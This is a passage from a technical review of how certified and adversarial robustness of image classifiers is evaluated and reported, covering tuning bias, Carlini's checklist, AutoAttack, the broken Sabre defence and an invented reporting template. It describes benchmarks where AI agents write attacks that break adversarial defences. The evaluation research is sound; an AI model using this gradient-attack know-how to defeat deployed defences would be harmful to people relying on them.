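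Trying several settings and publishing the best test result raises the reported accuracy even if all the settings are equally good. If ten such settings give results that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best result will on average be about 0.46 points above the mean. Choosing among checkpoints, the copies of a network saved during training, has the same effect, though usually a smaller one because checkpoints from one run resemble each other.

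*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* calls tuning on the evaluation images "seemingly standard practice" in certified training and follows it for its main comparison. In a cleaner experiment, it trains on the first 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images and chooses the weight of the IBP loss on the last 20%.

The choice of AD-CERT's teacher shows how selection can account for part of a lead. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, Melis and colleagues tried four teachers, and the students' certified accuracies were 35.21%, 35.60%, 35.61% and 35.84%. Their main comparison uses the best student, which is 0.32 points above the published result for CC-Dist. With the next-best student, the lead would have been 0.09 points.

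### Does certified training overtake PGD training?

Mao and colleagues report that certified training reaches higher adversarial accuracy than PGD training at large radii. In one of their two examples, CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, SABR reaches 36.11% and PGD training 35.93%, a difference of 18 test images.

The PGD-trained network was tested with AutoAttack, while the SABR network was tested with an attack combined with the verifier's search. Mao and colleagues consider this combination slightly stronger on such networks. If they are right, the difference in attacks can't explain SABR's lead.

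Chance could easily produce a lead of 18 images out of 10,000. The lead would reach two standard errors only if the two networks disagreed on about 80 images or fewer, which is very unlikely for networks trained in such different ways. Even the benchmark's six networks trained for certification at this radius had 2,526 images that some of them certified and others didn't.

The certificates don't show which network is more robust either, because SABR's certified accuracy of 35.34% is below the other network's 35.93% accuracy under attack.

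The larger problem is that the PGD baseline was trained differently across papers. Mao and colleagues trained it for 240 epochs. Melis and colleagues trained the same architecture with PGD for 30 epochs, using a different optimiser and learning rate, and De Palma did much the same.

| Network | Clean | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| SABR, Mao and colleagues | 52.71% | 36.11% |
| SABR, De Palma, mean of four runs | 52.34% | 36.03% |
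| PGD training, 240 epochs, Mao and colleagues | 78.71% | 35.93% |
| PGD training, 30 epochs, De Palma | 78.16% | 41.62% |
| PGD training, 30 epochs, Melis and colleagues | 76.14% | 42.55% |

Every adversarial figure here except the first comes from AutoAttack. The shorter schedule raised accuracy under attack by 6.6 points, probably because the longer one overfitted, although the change of optimiser may also have contributed. With the better baseline, PGD training leads SABR by more than five points under the same attack.

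These figures are still upper bounds, but SABR would be ahead only if AutoAttack overstated the other network's accuracy by more than five points. On nine of the ten leading CIFAR-10 models discussed earlier, a combination of 17 attacks lowered AutoAttack's figure by less than 0.2 points. The claim that certified training overtakes PGD training on CIFAR-10 at this radius therefore does not hold. Mao and colleagues themselves note that the best adversarial training methods remain ahead, and their table lists 42.48% for EDAC.

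### Copied baselines and unequal tuning

Besides using different verifiers and time limits, baseline figures copied from earlier papers may come from poorly tuned methods. Mao and colleagues also say that authors systematically tune their methods too little, because a modest result is enough to beat a weak baseline.

Their own example is MNIST at ε = 0.3. In the literature, IBP had a certified accuracy of 93.10% and the best later methods 93.62%. Mao and colleagues compare the shares of images without a certificate:

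$$\frac{100 - 93.10}{100 - 93.62} - 1 = 8.15\%$$

IBP's certified error was thus 8.15% higher than that of the best methods. After they had tuned all the methods in one library, IBP reached 93.80% and TAPS, now the best, 93.95%:

$$\frac{100 - 93.80}{100 - 93.95} - 1 = 2.48\%$$

TAPS's lead over IBP shrank from 52 images to 15. In repeated runs, the mean was 93.82% for IBP and 93.90% for TAPS. That 0.08-point difference is smaller than its standard error, so the three runs don't show that TAPS is better than IBP in this setting.

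Most of IBP's improvement seems to have come from tuning. With the settings from the literature, the new library gave 93.18%, 0.08 points above the published figure, and tuning added another 0.62 points. Mao and colleagues warn that the effects of tuning and of their corrections to the code can't be separated cleanly, because the corrections also made new settings possible.

Even methods run in a shared library may not be equally well tuned, though. SABR's results depend heavily on the size of the small box to which it applies IBP. On TinyImageNet, Mao and colleagues used a box with 0.4 times the full radius and got 20.96% certified accuracy, compared with 27.73% for MTL-IBP. They had mostly kept the box sizes from earlier papers and tried only larger ones. De Palma used 0.004 times the full radius, and his SABR networks averaged 26.46%, compared with 26.37% for his MTL-IBP networks, so MTL-IBP's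 lead of almost seven points disappeared.

*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* had already found that SABR performs about as well as MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet when carefully tuned. Melis and colleagues still copied the 20.96% into their 2026 comparison, which makes AD-CERT's lead over SABR look much larger than it would against De Palma's networks.

Retraining a baseline can make it look weaker than its published result. De Palma reported 64.60% certified accuracy for CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. When Melis and colleagues retrained it with their own teacher and the settings they used for AD-CERT, it reached 59.80%. The improvement of up to 5.40 points in their abstract is the lead over this retrained version, while the lead over the published result is about half a point. They acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap.

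### Comparisons that hold

Even a small difference shows which network is more robust if one network's certified accuracy is higher than the other's adversarial accuracy for the same images, radius and norm. A stronger attack or verifier could only widen the gap. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Mao and colleagues certified 93.95% of the images for their TAPS network, while their PGD-trained network had an adversarial accuracy of 93.83% under AutoAttack. The TAPS network is therefore robust on at least 12 more of the 10,000 test images.

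That proof covers two particular networks and one test set. A lead of 12 images could easily disappear on new images, and the certified accuracy of TAPS varies by about as much between seeds. A lead shows that one training method is better only if it is also large compared with the variation between test sets and between seeds, and if the weaker method's settings were tuned fairly.

SortNet, a design with a Lipschitz constant of 1, passes more of these tests. Its published certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 is 40.39%. None of the ReLU networks trained for certification by Mao and colleagues, De Palma or Melis and colleagues has adversarial accuracy above 36.8% at that radius. The gap of at least 3.6 points is about five standard errors even without pairing. The comparison holds even though SortNet's figure is copied from an earlier paper, since better tuning of SortNet would only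 increase its lead. But the certificate doesn't show that SortNet is more robust than the PGD-trained network with 42.55% adversarial accuracy.

The comparison between MTL-IBP and plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 is even clearer. Mao and colleagues tuned both methods in the same library. MTL-IBP has 64.41% certified accuracy and IBP has 56.10% accuracy under attack, so MTL-IBP's robust accuracy is at least 8.3 points higher. Across three seeds, the standard deviations of the two methods' certified accuracies were 0.37 and 0.68 points.

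## Which rules for honest reporting exist, and where do they fall short?

Unless certificates show which of two networks is more robust, the comparison depends on how hard the authors attacked and which settings they tried, and readers know only what the authors disclose. Researchers have written guidelines for reporting these details, a public leaderboard accepts only networks that meet its conditions, and some conferences require authors to fill in a form. None of these rules focuses on certified robustness, but most apply to the attack column of a certified-robustness table.

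### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues give the most detailed guidelines. Their checklist has three tiers: flaws that can invalidate a whole robustness claim, pitfalls that affect many defences, and special cases. They included each item because it would have exposed the error in several flawed evaluations they knew of.

Authors should begin by stating a threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can do. They should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. The defence may still rely on a small secret, such as noise drawn afresh for each input, if the secret is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out from the outputs. A fixed random vector added to every output fails this test, because an attacker can compare the actual output with the expected one and subtract the difference. A certified-robustness paper has to state part of the threat model anyway,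 since a certificate means nothing without a norm and a radius.

The next requirement is an adaptive attack, one designed for the defence being tested. Existing attacks and their default settings were tuned on older defences, so they may fail on a new one for reasons unrelated to robustness. Carlini and colleagues want authors to ask why their defence might stop the usual attacks, and then to build an attack that gets around the obstacle. They also warn against testing only with the attack used in training and running several nearly identical attacks.

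The remaining top-tier rules are mostly about disclosure. Authors should list every attack with its settings, and release their code and the exact network they tested, ideally with a one-line command that classifies an input. This saves others a lot of work. One team that re-examined the defences from a 2018 conference spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Authors should also quote the corrected accuracy for earlier defences that later attacks have weakened.

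Proofs are among the checklist's special cases, although Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs to attacks wherever proofs are possible. Few networks were suitable for proofs in 2019. Carlini and colleagues add that a proof covers only the tested images.

### What the warning signs detect

Several items are quick tests of the attack itself. Each compares two results whose order should be predictable.

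| Test | Expected result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Many gradient steps instead of one | More images broken | A faulty attack, a bad step size or misleading gradients |
| A larger radius | At least as many images broken | A faulty attack, since the larger region contains the smaller one |
| A very large radius | Accuracy no better than guessing | A faulty attack or masked gradients |
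| Twice as many steps | No more images broken | An attack that stopped too early |
| An attack without gradients | Fewer images broken than with gradients | Gradient masking |
| An attack made on a similar network | Fewer images broken than by a direct attack | Gradient masking |
| At least 10,000 random changes per image | Fewer images broken than with gradients | A gradient-based attack that needs improvement |
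| The same attack with the defence removed | Nearly all images broken | An attack that fails for reasons unrelated to the defence |

In the test with a very large radius, accuracy has an exact upper limit. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey. A deterministic network gives them all the same label, so with ten equally common classes it can be right on at most 10% of them. Any higher accuracy at that radius shows that the attack missed adversarial examples.

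Doubling the steps tests whether an attack has converged. In the results of Liu and colleagues described earlier, going from 10 to 20 steps lowered accuracy by 1.47 points, so 10 steps were too few. But accuracy also stays the same if the gradient is zero everywhere, because PGD then makes no progress however many steps it takes. Authors therefore also need the gradient-free test.

When a gradient-free attack does better than a gradient-based one, the author should run stronger attacks, but the result doesn't prove that the network is weak. Gradient-free attacks also do better on the CROWN-IBP network for MNIST described earlier, although 93.32% of the test images have a certificate.

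### AutoAttack as a minimum, and RobustBench

Croce and Hein argued in 2020 that guidelines were not enough, because even authors who tried to follow them could publish a badly wrong accuracy figure. They proposed AutoAttack as the "minimal test for any new defense", since it needs no tuning. For 48 of 49 deterministic models, it gave a lower accuracy than the model's original paper, by more than 10 points in 13 cases. They still saw a role for adaptive attacks and did not present AutoAttack as the strongest possible attack.

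*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a leaderboard built on AutoAttack, has stricter rules. It accepts only classifiers that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often defeat standard attacks without being much more robust. Authors must also have a public paper and share the trained network with the organisers, who run AutoAttack themselves. An entry without a shared network can appear temporarily, marked as unverified.

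A separate column of the leaderboard gives the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack or any other evaluation the organisers have received. For the leading CIFAR-10 entry in 2021, accuracy was 66.58% under AutoAttack, and the best known figure was 66.56%. The leaderboard's policy is therefore to report the lowest available figure, which outsiders can lower further.

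The software also prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient-based attacks left. The organisers added the warning because of Xiao's network, described earlier, where 30 restarts of Square Attack lowered accuracy from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40%.

Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, a record of the project's code repository stored in February 2026, shows a top CIFAR-10 accuracy of 73.71% at ε = 8/255 and a last code change 11 months earlier. The best known figures are only as current as the submissions. The eighth-place entry, a combination of networks, has 68.06%. It appears to be the "Mixing" model that kept 67.07% under the 17 attacks of Xie and colleagues, which would put it in tenth place.

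RobustBench is of limited use for certified robustness. It accepts provably robust networks but ranks them by attack results, and Croce and colleagues chose not to measure lower bounds. It excludes smoothed classifiers because their output is random. Its CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the ℓ∞ norm uses only 8/255, whereas much work on certified training reports results at 2/255, so authors working at the smaller radius have no shared list of corrected baselines.

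### What conferences require

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rejects submissions without a completed checklist. In the 2025 version, the conference asks whether the main experiments have error bars or significance tests, which source of variation these capture, and whether the error bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. It also asks for the settings, computing resources and instructions others would need to reproduce the results.

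Authors may answer "no" to a question on the form if they give a reason. The form would clarify what a ± sign means in a table of certified accuracies, but it has no question about attack strength. A paper could therefore satisfy it by reporting a carefully computed error bar for accuracy under an ineffective attack.

### A defence that broke the rules

In 2024, Diallo and Patras published a defence called Sabre at IEEE S&P, a leading security conference. (Sabre is unrelated to SABR, the certified-training method.) Sabre filters each input to remove adversarial changes, then passes the result to an adversarially trained network. Diallo and Patras claimed that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 from 29% to 11%.

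*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) found impossible or suspicious results in the Sabre paper's tables. Sabre kept about 92.66% accuracy at ε = 0.5, where an attacker can turn any image grey. On a set of speech recordings, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. 100-step PGD also did worse than a single-step attack. The Sabre paper reported 30% accuracy for adversarial training on MNIST at ε = 0.3, although correctly trained networks reach about 90%. This low baseline made Sabre's lead look much larger.

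The cause was one line in the evaluation code, which computed the gradient as if Sabre's filter returned its input unchanged. This technique is meant for filters without a usable gradient. Sabre's filter had a usable gradient, so the technique replaced it with a worse one. After Carlini removed the line, accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 fell below 5%, and with 100 steps instead of 7 it fell to 0%.

The authors changed their code three times in response, and Carlini broke each new version.

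| Version of the code | Why the attack failed | Carlini's change | Accuracy left on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The evaluation replaced a useful gradient | Removed the replacement | 0% |
| With rounding of the input | The gradient pointed away from adversarial examples | Replaced the gradient | 0% |
| With colour values cut to eight levels | The gradient was zero | Skipped this step during the attack, then restored it for the test | 0% |
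| Without rounding | Following the gradient raised accuracy to 100% | Reversed the direction of each step | 4% |

Carlini had to train the CIFAR-10 network himself for the version with rounding because the authors had not supplied one. They later released theirs, and he used it to break the next version. Without the released code, he could have pointed out the impossible figures but could not have found the faulty line.

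Diallo and Patras replied that they had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the most suitable of several attacks for each sample. They had left attacks designed for Sabre to future work, and they considered attacks without gradients outside their threat model. Carlini answered that anyone who can compute gradients can also ignore them, so a threat model that allows the stronger attacker includes the weaker one.

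Their definition of an adaptive attack is close to the per-example worst case, and Sabre shows the limits of that rule. The paper used five kinds of attack, including AutoAttack. Taking the minimum over attacks helps when they fail on different images, but it can't correct an error that affects all of them, such as when they all receive the same useless gradient.

Reviewers could have caught the problem by applying the 2019 checklist. Carlini gave the checklist and images from the paper to the language model GPT-4, which picked out the accuracy at ε = 0.5 and the improvement under attack. The authors objected that generative models should not judge research papers, but Carlini had confirmed both findings himself.

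### Following the rules is not enough

Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". Some useless defences probably pass every item, and some of the strongest defences don't. The first item is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. They also expected authors' typical mistakes to change after 2019, so a list of past mistakes could never be complete.

Passing all the checks proves very little about the defence, but they are still worth running because a failure can prove that an evaluation is wrong, as accuracy of 92% on grey images does. In certified papers, the undecided share also limits how much an overlooked flaw in the attacks can matter.

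### Overfitting to a fixed suite

If every paper uses AutoAttack, researchers will tend to keep changes that raise accuracy under AutoAttack, whether or not those changes make a network more robust. A researcher who tries 20 ideas and publishes the one with the best AutoAttack accuracy may have unintentionally selected the one that AutoAttack is worst at attacking.

One entry in the stored leaderboard may be an example. Its paper reports that modifying a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.07% to 72.08%, but Ecosyste.ms lists 68.94% for the modified network. The table uses the best known figures for other entries, so a further attack probably lowered this one. That attack might have lowered the original network's accuracy as well, so the two figures don't show that the modification did harm, but the reported one-point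 gain is now unsupported.

RobustBench accepts adaptive attacks from outsiders, especially where its warning appears. It explains that it doesn't require them because they take a lot of time and by definition can't be standardised. A leaderboard has to compare networks under the same test, but adaptive attacks are tailored to each network.

Certified training carries a similar risk, since authors can tune a network to suit one verifier and its time limit. The consequences are milder because a sound certificate remains true, although the tuning may make the network look better than equally robust networks that are harder to verify.

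*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even a simple detector recognises nearly all the altered images. But AutoAttack doesn't try to evade detectors, though an attacker who knew about one would. The result matters for systems that include a detector, which would need to be tested with an adaptive attack. It doesn't affect the usual tables, which report the accuracy of classifiers without a detector.

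### Can software make thorough attacks cheap?

Thorough testing takes computing time and expert labour, and better algorithms have reduced the computing time. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) introduces an attack that chooses starting directions to suit the network instead of drawing them at random, and stops spending steps on images where it seems unlikely to succeed. The paper reports that this attack reduced accuracy more than existing attacks did on every network tested, with about a tenth of the iterations on average. Adding its choice of starting directions to ordinary PGD lowered accuracy by 0.42 to 1.04 points on three defences and by 14.90 points on a fourth, Feature Scatter.

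Expert labour is harder to replace, because someone has to understand each defence and write an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents, programs in which a language model writes and runs code by itself, can do this. It contains 24 defences written as exercises and 51 from the code of real research projects. Agents built for other tasks broke none of them. The benchmark's own agents, which work through four steps modelled on how a human would proceed, did better:

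| Agent | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest single agent, March 2025 | 75% (18 of 24) | 17% (9 of 51) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, final version | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4, final version | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents, final version | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real defences as the other model. Research code is harder to attack because it may process images before or after classification, reject suspicious inputs or change the network's structure, and the agent must make all of this work with a gradient-based attack. Agents have become much more capable since *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), so they can probably break a larger share of the defences now. *Claudini* (2026), in which agents repeatedly write and improve attack algorithms, argues that defences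 should at least be tested with this kind of automated search.

A first adaptive test already takes much less work with an agent, and a successful attack is easy to check. Testing the altered images on the original network also catches an agent that "succeeded" by changing the defence. If the agent fails, the author has learned no more than from any other failed attack. A paper that relies on such a test should therefore name the agent and report how much computation the agent had, just as it would report the number of steps and restarts for PGD.

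### What an average hides

Accuracy at a single perturbation size doesn't measure how small a change is enough to make a network misclassify its weakest inputs. Two networks can both keep 50% accuracy at 8/255 even if most of the misclassified images need a change of 7/255 in one network and only 1/255 in the other.

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, propose to look for weak points by planting them. A canary in their sense is a training image with a deliberately wrong label. They start with a reference network and find the strongest wrong class for each image. If $m(x)$ is the correct class's lead over that class, they estimate the smallest lead an attacker could leave:

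$$s(x) = m(x) - \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x m(x)\rVert_1$$

An ℓ∞ attacker can move every colour value by ε in the worst direction, so if the network were linear, the lead would fall by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. The score is the lead minus this fall. For example, with a lead of 2, a sum of 50 and ε = 8/255, the score is 2 − 50 × 8/255, or about 0.43. Jung and Szyller choose the images with the lowest scores as canaries and label each one with its strongest wrong class. They then train the defence as usual, with canaries making up 1% or 5% of the data.

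After training, they keep the canaries that the network gives the planted label and use 20 steps of PGD to try to restore the original label. These results are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with 1% canaries. The second column of figures shows how often an attack changed correctly classified ordinary images to a chosen wrong class.

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary images changed | Canaries restored |
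|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.31% | 36.82% | 91.10% |
| MART | 52.72% | 35.49% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 38.65% | 64.29% |

TRADES is another variant of adversarial training. The three networks differ by less than 3 points in accuracy under attack, but by up to 27 points in how often the attack restored a canary. With standard adversarial training, a radius of 4/255 was enough to restore 61.13% of the canaries.

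Jung and Szyller read the high rates as weaknesses that normal testing misses, but the canaries' wrong labels may be a simpler explanation for much of the difference. The attack pushes the network back towards the answer that all its other training images support, so a memorised mistake would be expected to be easier to undo than a correct answer. Their control experiment with TRADES fits this explanation. Even when they picked the canaries and wrong labels at random, the attack restored 52.27% of the canaries the network had learned, compared with 38.78% success on ordinary images.

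On networks with certificates, none of the attacks tried succeeded inside a certified radius. The average certified radius was much smaller for canaries than for ordinary images. With CROWN-IBP, it was 0.0090 for canaries and 0.0459 for ordinary images, or about 2.3/255 and 11.7/255. About 4.6% of the canaries had a radius of zero. A small radius around a planted label isn't necessarily bad, since it means the network can't be proven to keep giving a wrong answer.

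The audit also requires training a new network on altered data, so it tests a training method rather than the network in a paper's table. A certified-robustness paper can show its network's weakest inputs more directly by reporting certified and adversarial accuracy at several radii, or the results for each image.

### A model reporting statement

The statement below applies these rules to one row of a certified-robustness table. The network, the baseline and all the numbers are invented.

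| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Claim | More certified images than the baseline |
| Threat model | ℓ∞ norm, ε = 2/255 on colour values from 0 to 1, before normalisation; attacker knows the whole network |
| Test images | All 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, for every figure |
| Clean accuracy | 79.40% |
| Certified accuracy | 64.90%; branch and bound, 1,000 seconds per image, timeouts counted as uncertified |
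| AutoAttack, standard version | 68.52% |
| PGD, margin loss, 200 steps, 20 restarts | 68.71% |
| AutoAttack and PGD, per-example worst case | 68.47% |
| Verifier's own search | 21 further images broken |
| **Adversarial accuracy, all searches together** | **68.26%** |
| Undecided share | 3.36 points (336 images) |
| Contradictions | None, including on 500 broken images also given to the verifier |
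| Attack checks | No further images broken with 400 PGD steps; 3 images broken only by Square Attack |
| Choice of settings | On 5,000 held-out training images; a single evaluation on the test set |
| Five training runs, mean and standard deviation | Certified 64.7% ± 0.3; adversarial 68.1% ± 0.3; run for this table chosen in advance |
| Baseline, with the same tuning effort and attacks | Certified 63.10%; adversarial 67.20% |
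| Paired comparison of certificates | 612 images certified only for the new network, 432 only for the baseline; lead of 1.80 points, standard error 0.32 |
| Released material | Code, trained networks, altered images and results for each image |

This invented paper claims only to certify more images. Its network's certified accuracy of 64.90% is below the baseline's adversarial accuracy of 67.20%, so the baseline could still be the more robust network.
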